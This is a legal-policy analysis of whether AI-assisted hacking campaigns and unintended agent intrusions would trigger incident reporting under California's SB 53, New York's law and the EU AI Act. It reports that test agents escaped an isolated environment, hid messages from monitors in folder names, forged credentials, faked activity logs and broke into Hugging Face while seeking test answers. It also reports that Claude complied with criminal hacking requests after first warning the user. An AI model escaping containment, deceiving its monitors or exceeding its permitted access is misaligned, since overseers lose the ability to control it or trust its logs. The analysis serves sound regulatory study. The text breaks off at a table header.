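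GTG-2002 probably fails the autonomy element, and more clearly than GTG-1002, whose operators left Claude alone for hours. The instruction file alone would not be enough for it to fail, because ordering a crime is not the same as supervising it. But Anthropic also describes Claude giving "real-time assistance" during live intrusions and devising new disguises for the hacking tool after the first ones failed. In the simulated summary, the user asks Claude to repair broken tools and names particular databases to extract. An operator who stays at the keyboard, reads the results and asks for the next step is intervening throughout.

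The extortion entry would have fitted almost perfectly if the operator had started the agent and left it to run unsupervised. The casualty figure would also have been a more serious concern, since the victims included healthcare and emergency services. Their systems presumably kept running, because the criminal threatened to publish data and did not encrypt it. But a simulated report on one victim lists destroying backups and encrypting the whole network among the actions the access made possible.

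### Three mass intrusions in 2026

The first of three larger campaigns began in December 2025. An unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to steal data from the Mexican government. According to Claims Journal (2026), the Israeli startup Gambit Security found that the attacker took 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, helped Gambit investigate and published its own account, *AI in the Breach* (2026).

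Amazon disclosed the second campaign in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The report describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which companies place between their networks and the internet.

The third is the most autonomous large theft in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic attributes it to a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. Anthropic tracks the group's suspected affiliates together as GTG-50014. The affiliate broke into an online software provider and used that access to reach the provider's customers.

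| | Mexican government | FortiGate devices | Software provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2025 to February 2026 | January 11 to February 18, 2026 | Not given; Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Victims | 9 or 10 government agencies and some other bodies | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | The provider and about 200 of its customers |
| Data taken | Tax, voter, vehicle and civil registry records | Device settings and passwords; some organizations' complete login databases | Customer data and over 2,100 sets of login tokens |
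| Published losses | None | None | None |
| Human part | More than 1,000 prompts | Ran the tools and chose where to persist | Apparently very little during the theft |

SB 53 took effect partway through the Mexican campaign and covered all of the FortiGate campaign. New York's law covered none of them.

### How much people controlled

Accounts of the Mexican campaign differ on some basic facts. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports nine affected agencies and attributes the attack to a small group. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports ten agencies and a financial institution. Both articles rely on Gambit's research.

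Security Affairs also reported that the attackers sent Claude Code over 1,000 prompts, which is at least 33 a day if the activity lasted a month, or 13 a day if it lasted two and a half months. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but then complied and ran thousands of commands. A person who reads results and writes a new request a dozen or more times a day is closely involved, even if each request sets off several commands. The campaign as a whole therefore does not meet the autonomy element.

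The intrusion at the water utility that serves Monterrey is harder to classify than the rest of the campaign. The attacker asked Claude to survey the office network, and Claude found a server connecting that network to the equipment that controls water and drainage. Claude recognized the server's importance without being told about industrial systems. It researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had been interested in industrial systems beforehand, and its account mentions no human approval of the password attack.

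If one of the passwords had worked and Claude had then interrupted the water supply, it would have been hard to argue that a person had meaningfully overseen that act. But an agent that gets into a control system may still not know how to do harm with it. Dragos concluded that current models offered no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and said it had not yet seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The episode is better evidence that an agent may choose a dangerous target on its own than that it could injure more than 50 people.

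The FortiGate campaign was barely AI-orchestrated. The attackers ran the operation themselves and used AI to write scripts, plan attacks and suggest commands. In one case, they gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network and asked for a plan to reach systems they could not get into. AWS found that the attackers struggled whenever conditions differed from such a plan and moved on when a target was well defended.

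Some of their scripts presumably ran unattended, but the definition requires *the model* to engage in unsupervised conduct, and a model that writes a script has finished its work before the script scans the internet overnight. A developer could also rely on the exclusion for publicly available information more easily here than for GTG-1002, because much of what the models supplied was advice about well-known techniques.

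In the theft from the software provider, by contrast, Anthropic says AI agents "performed nearly all of the work". The agents took about 34 hours to collect login tokens for the Microsoft accounts of more than 40 companies. Anthropic lists GTG-50014 among the operations that ran "with minimal human input or supervision". It says the criminals behind such operations give the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen password, and let it examine the system, write and run code, and continue until it finishes. Very often, the criminals don't understand the victim's system themselves.

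Anthropic adds that people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money. But they chose targets before the theft and reviewed the results after it, when they could no longer stop it. Anthropic doesn't report that they approved the main escalations in advance, as GTG-1002's operators did. On the published facts, this is the best candidate among the criminal campaigns for meeting the autonomy element. However, "minimal" supervision is still some supervision, and a detailed log might show more intervention than Anthropic's brief description does.

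The extortion and theft entries lead to different results in this case. If people made the demands, as Anthropic's remark about making money suggests, then the extortion was human conduct even if the theft was not. Any ransom paid would then result partly from the unsupervised theft and partly from a threat that people supervised. One could still say that the payment arose from an incident involving the theft, because the wording does not require the model's conduct to be the only cause.

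One stage of GTG-50020, another operation in the same report, fits the autonomy wording even more closely. Its agents tested websites for weaknesses and exploited them "without human supervision". However, Anthropic does not connect that stage to a particular loss. The group's only theft with a dollar figure attached was of 26 gigabytes from a single victim, for which it hoped to be paid $1.5 to $2.5 million. It would take more than 400 payments of $2.5 million to pass $1 billion.

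As with GTG-1002, it is uncertain whether the models were above the computing threshold. Anthropic said that the criminals used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

### One incident or hundreds

Neither state defines "incident". In the FortiGate campaign, one group used one method to compromise hundreds of devices, so the campaign could be a single incident or several hundred. The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from California's bill counts against treating a whole campaign as one incident merely because one criminal planned it.

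The rest of the sentence partly clarifies what counts as a single incident. One incident can kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so having many victims doesn't by itself turn it into several incidents. The definition also ties the incident to a model "doing" something, which suggests focusing more on the harmful act than on the criminal's overall plan.

Insurers have fought over a similar question, because policies often limit payment for each "occurrence". After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two plane crashes, which happened within 20 minutes of each other, were two occurrences, and the insurers argued that they were one. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, largely because the insurers had agreed to different wording. A hacking campaign lasting weeks could surely divide courts in the same way.

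A reasonable test is whether the losses came from the same successful break-in. The software provider's 200 customers lost data through one break-in at one company, so their losses look like one incident. The FortiGate attackers had to log in to each exposed device, and a weak password at one company did not open another company's firewall. Their campaign looks like hundreds of incidents, though probably fewer than 600, because AWS saw clusters of devices that seemed to belong to the same large organization or to a contractor managing several clients' networks.

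The Mexican thefts probably fall somewhere between, since the attackers broke into several separate agencies but may have used access or data from one to get into another. The OECD runs a monitor that logs AI incidents from news articles, and its entries show how easily the count can change. *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026) treats all the firewalls as one incident. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) likewise groups the government thefts together, but the water utility has its own entry, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). The entries are AI-generated and the OECD does not present them as its official view, so they don't indicate what a court would decide.

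More autonomy might make it easier to treat many attacks as one incident. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. If a person starts each attack, each start is a natural place to separate incidents, but an agent that works through a list of targets on one instruction leaves no later human decision to separate them by. A prosecutor could compare the agent to a self-spreading worm, which people usually treat as one event however many machines it infects. The defense would reply that each break-in still had to succeed separately. That is probably right under the enacted wording, but it is less convincing for one automated run than for weeks of work by a person.

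### What it would take to reach $1 billion

If 600 organizations each lost $200,000 and a court added all the losses together, the total would be $120 million, or 12% of the threshold. To exceed the threshold, 600 victims would have to lose an average of more than about $1.67 million, or more than 5,000 victims would have to lose $200,000 each.

| Campaign | Victims counted | Average loss needed to pass $1 billion |
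|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | 17 | $58.8 million |
| Mexican government | 9 agencies | $111.1 million |
| Software provider | 200 customers | $5 million |
| FortiGate devices | 600, if each belonged to a different victim | $1.67 million |

No published evidence suggests losses near any of these averages. Losses from hacking are often very uneven, though, and one company can lose more than hundreds of others combined. If 599 victims lost $200,000 each, the last would have to lose about $880 million to bring the total to $1 billion. Whether the intrusions count as one incident or many would then affect only the 12% of losses that fell on the other 599 victims.

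Losses from the stolen Mexican records would need to average only $5.13 across the 195 million taxpayer records to reach the $1 billion threshold. But the tax authority still has the records, so its own loss may be small, as with the secrets GTG-1002 stole. Fraud against the people in the records would be a real loss, but it would result from later crimes, possibly by other people, and someone would have to trace it back to the theft. There are also more records than people in Mexico, so they can't each represent a different living person.

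Another GTG-50014 intrusion came closer to having enough victims. It took data from thousands of organizations that were customers of a second software company, whereas the more autonomous intrusion reached only 200 customers. If 5,001 organizations each lost $200,000, the total would pass $1 billion, and the single-incident element would be fairly easy to meet because they all lost data through one supplier. But the autonomy element would be the obstacle, because Anthropic describes a person exploiting the original weakness and using Claude to speed up the work, mainly by interpreting the company's software and building tools to extract data.

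Anthropic wrote in its report that autonomy and harm are "separate axes" and that people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. The statutes require both autonomy and harm in the same incident. The same group carried out both the larger and the smaller intrusion within a few months, so a frontier developer assessing future risk could reasonably ask what would happen if an agent carried out the larger one with as little help as in the smaller one.

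### Attacks that use several models

In the Mexican campaign, Dragos found that Claude planned the intrusion and built and ran the tools, while OpenAI's models mostly analyzed the data that came back. When an intrusion uses several models, each developer has to ask whether its own model would materially contribute to the full $1 billion, which is not divided between them. Two or more companies could therefore face a catastrophic risk from the same incident.

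The model that contributes to the harm may not have to be the one acting without supervision. The definition refers to a developer's deployment of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model" doing one of the listed things. Read literally, these could be different models. If Claude carried out an unsupervised attack using a plan from an OpenAI model, OpenAI might have to count the risk too. A court could instead read both phrases as meaning the same model, which would be more natural in a law about each company's own models.

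A company whose model only summarized stolen files would have better defenses. Its model received the files after they had been stolen, so the company could deny that the model contributed to the loss. The exclusion for harm in combination with other software would support this argument, since another company's model is presumably software. The defense would be weaker if the summaries helped the attackers choose their next target, and Dragos's description of the two models working together suggests they did.

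Attackers can also have one model check another's work. In a campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist's agents vetted findings from different AI models. An operation with several layers of AI review can still meet the autonomy element, because even careful AI review is not human oversight. But a person who copies output from one model into another has to stay involved, and will often decide what to pass on.

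Splitting the work also makes detection harder, because each company sees only the requests sent to its own models. AWS found at least two AI providers in the FortiGate campaign but did not name them, and those companies may not have recognized their involvement until someone else told them. Anthropic investigated the Mexican campaign after Gambit came forward with its findings. California's reporting period starts only when a company discovers an incident, so it may never start for a company that sees one harmless-looking part of a campaign.

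Stolen access keys also make it less clear who the model's user is. ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from companies that pay for Claude and ran later attacks through those companies' accounts. The evasion element covers a model that evades the control of its "user", which more naturally means the person giving the instructions. One could argue that the paying customer was the user and had lost control, but that loss came from the theft of the key, and the model did nothing to escape the customer.

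### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers because its developer publishes the weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Public reports by AI companies could therefore miss some of the most serious campaigns.

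Publishing the weights counts as deployment in both states, because the definition includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". If the model is above the computing threshold, its developer has to consider what criminals might do with it. But the developer will usually have no logs of an attack, no account to close and little chance of discovering an incident that it would have to report. Investigators might not be able to identify the model either, since an attacker can rename it or change its behavior with further training.

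Further training also creates a problem with the definition. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. Both laws count the original training, so the modified model has 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. But it may not have a frontier developer. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company used that much itself.

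The second company probably qualifies as a frontier developer if the original training counts toward what it used, as it does toward the model's total under the law. If it doesn't count, the model has no frontier developer and cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, however much damage it could do. The New York State Senate's text has the same problem because it uses the same wording.

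California's legislators recognized that SB 53 could miss some dangerous models. They wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot rely on it by arguing that criminals could have got the same attack code from an open model they had downloaded.

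### Results under the EU code

All four campaigns are relevant to the risk of cyber offence listed in the EU code. Whether any of them was a serious incident depends on the harm that followed, at least on the narrower reading of the code.

| Campaign | Cyber offence | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Good fit, because one person did work that would once have needed a team | Possible, because the stolen data included patient records |
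| Mexican government | Good fit, because AI sped up attacks on many government systems | Doubtful, because the known victims were outside the EU; the water utility was a near miss |
| FortiGate devices | Good fit on lower barriers to entry, weak on sophistication | No listed outcome known, but attempts to reach backup systems suggest that ransomware could have followed |
| GTG-50014 | Good fit on both scale and automation | Plausible, because of the amount of personal data and some victims in France |

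The GTG-2002 campaign took place around the time duties under the EU AI Act began, so the extra time the Act allows for older models may apply.

The case for a report is strongest for GTG-50014. In another intrusion, the group took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment-card records from a technology provider. It also broke into a French retail chain, and one French-speaking member used Claude to develop a shop selling stolen card details. If that person lives in the EU, running the shop almost certainly breaks the GDPR. That would infringe a fundamental-rights obligation, and such an infringement was hard to find in GTG-1002's case. Anthropic wrote that it had contacted government authorities about the group but did not say which ones.

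## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, whereas people ordered all the intrusions described so far.

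SB 53 and the EU's duties applied by then, but New York's law did not. This case more plausibly meets both the autonomy and evasion elements than the earlier cases do, so the harm threshold is the main obstacle under state law.

### From the test environment to Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. In disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. The agents could install software through an internal service but had no other route to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and got out through it. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

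An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, carried out the rest. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced the events back to May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Agents in training runs try to get around the block on internet access, start leaving each other messages in the software service, and get online; an OpenAI team notices some of this |
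| June 26–July 5 | Agents take administrator control of the service and overload it; OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8–9 | Agents get online again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach, not knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the breach |
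| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets for users. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They went from one worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part, according to the court complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

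Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, but it found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost, and there are no reports of injuries.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI learned of its part a week after the break-in ended, and only because of an alert about other activity by its agents on its network. It had missed earlier chances. On June 27, for example, staff traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

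### Whether anyone was in control

Breaking into live servers and copying private code is a cyberattack in the everyday sense. OpenAI's staff had assigned the agents hacking exercises, but they had not ordered this attack, and assigning a task does not amount to supervising it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

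Nobody at OpenAI knew from July 11 to July 13 that the agents were inside Hugging Face, so its staff had no chance to approve or refuse the intrusion. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, read summaries and approved the main steps of their attacks. OpenAI's best argument against the autonomy element is that it had monitoring tools and people on call, who reviewed the agents' activity on June 27 and shut down the software service on July 5. But both decisions concerned earlier conduct inside OpenAI's network.

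The autonomy element is very probably met, even though Hugging Face's security team stopped the attack, which could literally be read as human intervention. If a victim's defense counted, any attack that somebody eventually stopped would fall outside the definition, including one that had already cost $5 billion, and the legislature can hardly have intended that.

The evasion element is at least as easy to meet. OpenAI wrote that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet". They did so without a user urging them to, whereas GTG-1002's operators had to trick Claude into ignoring its developer's limits.

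The statute does not distinguish between reasons for evading control, so it can cover the agents even though they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. OpenAI had also limited where they could act, and they broke that limit to reach the goal. OpenAI later regained control by removing 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and, on July 25, stopping all use of the research model. That makes little difference, because the agents had already evaded its control.

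The remaining preliminary tests appear easy to meet. Two of OpenAI's strongest models very likely meet the computing threshold, and it does not matter that the research model was never on sale.

### A small loss and a possible catastrophe

The known harm is far below $1 billion. Hugging Face lost time and the secrecy of some code and data. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its network, and its losses might also count, since the definition doesn't require the damaged property to belong to an outsider. A hypothetical combined loss of $50 million would be 5% of the threshold.

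A larger loss would probably have met the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Hundreds of agents in separate test runs took part, but they shared stolen credentials and attacked the same company's systems over less than three days. The agents also got into four accounts, each on a different outside online service. They used two of the accounts to relay or store material for the attack and only read data in the other two, so the first two are more clearly part of the same incident.

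Whether the intrusion revealed a *risk* of a billion-dollar loss is a harder question. Hugging Face supplies software, models and data to many other organizations, and the agents gained the ability to change some of its private source code. On July 13 they altered a private repository and submitted a draft change for review, but the change never reached a released product. If harmful code had reached 10,000 organizations through Hugging Face and cost each an average of $100,000, this single intrusion would have caused $1 billion in losses.

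However, the agents were looking for test answers and, unlike a criminal who plans to encrypt his victims' files, had no evident reason to damage anything. Agents can still cause damage without intending to. A few days earlier, these agents had used OpenAI's software service so heavily that it became unavailable, which did nothing to help them pass the test. A developer assessing a similar model would have to consider both accidents and the possibility that another agent or a criminal might use the same abilities for something worse.

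SB 53's framework duties apply to the intrusion more directly than its incident reporting rules do. A large frontier developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including risks from a model that circumvents oversight mechanisms. OpenAI's regular summaries to the state must cover "any assessment" of such risks, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from the state's Office of Emergency Services. The company could therefore have to account for the intrusion in those summaries even if it never had to report it as an incident.

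### Loss of control without an injury

OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but this was not a critical safety incident because nobody was hurt. If the agents had disrupted a hospital's computers while looking for the answers, and this had harmed a patient, OpenAI would have had to report the same failure.

The intrusion would almost certainly have met the broader July 2025 wording, because Hugging Face had to repair its systems and the agents copied its private data. The legislature removed property damage from this category, which was probably the most important drafting change for this case.

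The category for breaches of model weights fails for the same reason, even though Hugging Face stores the weights of a great many models.

It is harder to say whether the intrusion caused harm from a materialized catastrophic risk. On the narrow reading, no such risk materialized, because the losses were too small. On the broad reading, the repair costs are enough if the intrusion had a real prospect of causing a billion-dollar loss. For the spies and criminals, the outcome on the broad reading mostly depended on the disputed question of human oversight. Here the agents meet both alternative elements, so OpenAI's duty to report could depend entirely on the meaning of "materialization" and on how serious a court considers the danger to Hugging Face's customers.

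### Deceiving the developer

The deception category is the most likely of the four to apply because it does not require injury. Its first requirement is that the agents used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring.

The agents did several things that could count as deceptive. Most importantly, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. METR investigated the intrusion with Redwood Research.

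| What the agents did | Case for calling it deception of OpenAI | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Faked parts of their activity logs | OpenAI could rely on those logs to see what agents had done | The false entries may have been meant for the test's scoring system |
| Forged administrator credentials | They presented false proof of their authority to OpenAI's service | They misled a program, and no person believed anything false |
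| Stored altered software under a trusted name | Anyone using the service would have received something other than what they asked for | The aim was to pass the test |
| Hid messages in the names of folders | Staff would not expect to find messages there | An unusual channel is not necessarily a deceptive one |

A technique can be deceptive and used against a company even if no employee falls for it, so the statute's wording gives OpenAI little support if it argues that fooling a program is not the same as deceiving a company. Counting only deception of humans would also exclude a model that fooled all the automated monitors, which is probably the most worrying case. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing.

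The purpose of the deception matters more. Forging credentials subverts controls fairly directly, because those controls limit who may do what. Faking a log entry subverts monitoring if the agent does it to hide its conduct. If the agent does it to convince an automated grader that it has solved a puzzle, it is cheating but may not be interfering with oversight. A single false entry could serve both purposes.

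SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out this kind of deception, and OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities. Several accounts of the law overstate the exception. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reportable incidents as those that happen outside an evaluation.

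OpenAI could reply that hacking normally involves deception, so a test that reduces a model's safeguards and tells it to hack is also designed to bring out deception. This argument is fair for anything the agents did to their assigned targets, but weak for what they did to OpenAI's own systems, which were supposed to contain the test and were not part of the exercise. OpenAI called the models' actions unintended, so it would have trouble arguing that it had designed the test to produce them.

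The most doubtful requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute gives no baseline for the increase, but a natural one is the risk the developer had reason to expect before the deception was discovered. If OpenAI had believed that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the deception showed that the chance was closer to 1 in 1,000, the risk would still be small but ten times higher than OpenAI had thought, which is surely a material increase.

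The deception arguably increased the risk because a developer can stop a dangerous agent only if it knows what the agent is doing. These agents were online for about 11 days before the July 19 alert, and they broke into another company during that time. But the delay may have had little to do with deception. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs as early as May and either did not grasp their importance or did not pass them on. The wording requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, so evidence that the models were excellent at hacking is not enough on its own.

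OpenAI therefore probably cannot rely on the evaluation exception, but it can reasonably argue that the agents' deception was too minor or incidental to qualify. The logs would largely resolve this question. The category appears to be satisfied if they show that agents deliberately hid the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's monitors, but not if they show only that agents padded their answers to a test.

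A later disclosure raises the same question outside a test. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The exception for evaluations would not cover agents doing ordinary work. However, being able to suppress an alert does not mean that an agent did so, and an agent can disable a monitor without deceiving anyone.

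### The state's position and Senator Wiener's

California officials say OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

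Neither Snow nor the spokesperson explained which requirement was missing. Snow's remark fits the narrow reading of "materialization", and it is right about the categories that require an injury. But he made it about two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The spokesperson's statement came after those reports, but it is too general to settle anything, because even the broadest reading of SB 53 would exclude most cybersecurity incidents.

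The office's opinion deserves some weight because the office receives the reports, but the opinion does not bind courts, and the attorney general, who enforces the law, could disagree. Establishing deception also requires facts that the developer holds. METR and Redwood studied only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

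When the news broke in July, Senator Wiener defended SB 53, telling KQED that it was meaningful but that the work was not finished. By September his emphasis had shifted to SB 1047, his earlier bill. He told Mission Local he believed that it would have covered the intrusion and that its critics had been wrong to dismiss such risks as science fiction. That month he and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" and urged AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

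Wiener is probably right about SB 1047. It would have required developers to report a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, or a critical failure of their controls, even if no one was injured. Both happened here. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection that it can now raise to the deception category.

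Governor Newsom's office responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review does not cover the reporting categories, so closing this gap would take new legislation.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The complaint relies on two older bodies of law: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53.

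A breach of SB 53 could in principle still support the state's case, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. But Bonta has good reasons to prefer the older laws, which do not require him to prove a catastrophic risk, a death or a billion-dollar loss, or to contradict the Office of Emergency Services.

The drawback is a much smaller penalty for each violation. The complaint seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far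 higher if the court counted differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and is seeking court orders that would change how it tests models. Those could cost the company much more than the penalties.

The main allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint, as quoted by Johnson, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and "without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

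These phrases resemble SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" and "no meaningful human oversight", and a ruling for the state would help show that a developer should expect autonomous intrusions. It would not by itself show that a loss of more than $1 billion was foreseeable. The complaint comes closest to describing a loss of that size when it warns that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that depends on a computer or the internet.

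The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehavior and try to deceive monitors. If Bonta proves this about a particular model and a particular event, he will have proved much of what the deception category requires, even though his current case apparently does not depend on it. The evidence could support a later claim under SB 53.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. His response is a better answer to the claim that OpenAI hid the Hugging Face intrusion, which it disclosed within about a day of making the connection, than to the claim that it was careless beforehand. If other labs also knew about the problem, the attack was more foreseeable.

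### Whether EU law covers testing before release

The intrusion fits two of the risks that the EU code lists. It is a clear example of cyber offence and the closest match so far for loss of control, since OpenAI could not reliably direct or contain its agents. It is harder to determine whether the AI Act covers the test at all.

Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exempts the companies' testing from the law. The argument is strong for the research model, which OpenAI was testing internally and never intended to release.

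The argument that the model was unreleased is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21, it contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with an unreleased model, and its August report refers to the version that customers can buy. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on one of Hugging Face's production workers and copied rows from a private dataset. OpenAI could say that it was testing a different version, without the usual filters, but those filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and the duties apply to the model. Because agents running on both models shared credentials and techniques, the Commission could examine most of the intrusion by asking what GPT-5.6 Sol contributed.

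The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a further counter-argument is that the intrusion was such testing because it reached Hugging Face's live servers. However, the Act defines this testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data, which describes a planned trial better than an escape.

The structure of the Act better supports applying its duties before release. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as its sale and use, and a recital calls for them to evaluate models, particularly before first release. These passages would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI can answer that they describe what a company must have done by the time it releases a model, so they never apply to a prototype that stays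 in the laboratory. On balance, the exemption probably protects the research model considered alone, but not the company's conduct as a whole.

If the Act applies, whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depends, as with GTG-1002, on how the code is read. On the wider reading, the break-in was reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI would have had five days from July 20 to report it. On the narrower reading, it was reportable only if it led to one of the outcomes in Article 3(49). Serious harm to property is doubtful because Hugging Face could rebuild its machines, and whether data-protection rules were infringed depends on whose data the five customer datasets contained. A company that had read the Commission's draft guidance could reasonably have disagreed with Bastians and Herbosch's view that the intrusion was reportable.

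The Commission has asked OpenAI how it contains and tests its models. It has asked the same of Anthropic, whose models also made unintended intrusions. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Hugging Face intrusion ended 20 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, so OpenAI could object to a fine for the break-in itself. OpenAI would find it harder to object to questions about how it has tested its models since that date.

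## Unintended intrusions by Claude models during tests and internal use

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 led Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. The search found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, describes them. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in records that the first search had missed. By then the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had caught Claude Mythos 5 attacking third parties during one of its tests. In October Anthropic also reported milder misbehavior on real websites, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

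Nobody ordered Claude to attack these third parties. Unlike the agents that reached Hugging Face, it mostly did not have to break through a barrier, because it already had internet access. SB 53 and the EU's duties were in force in both cases.

### Accidental and deliberate internet access

Anthropic's four cases all arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The testing company Irregular built the environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

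| Model | What it did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
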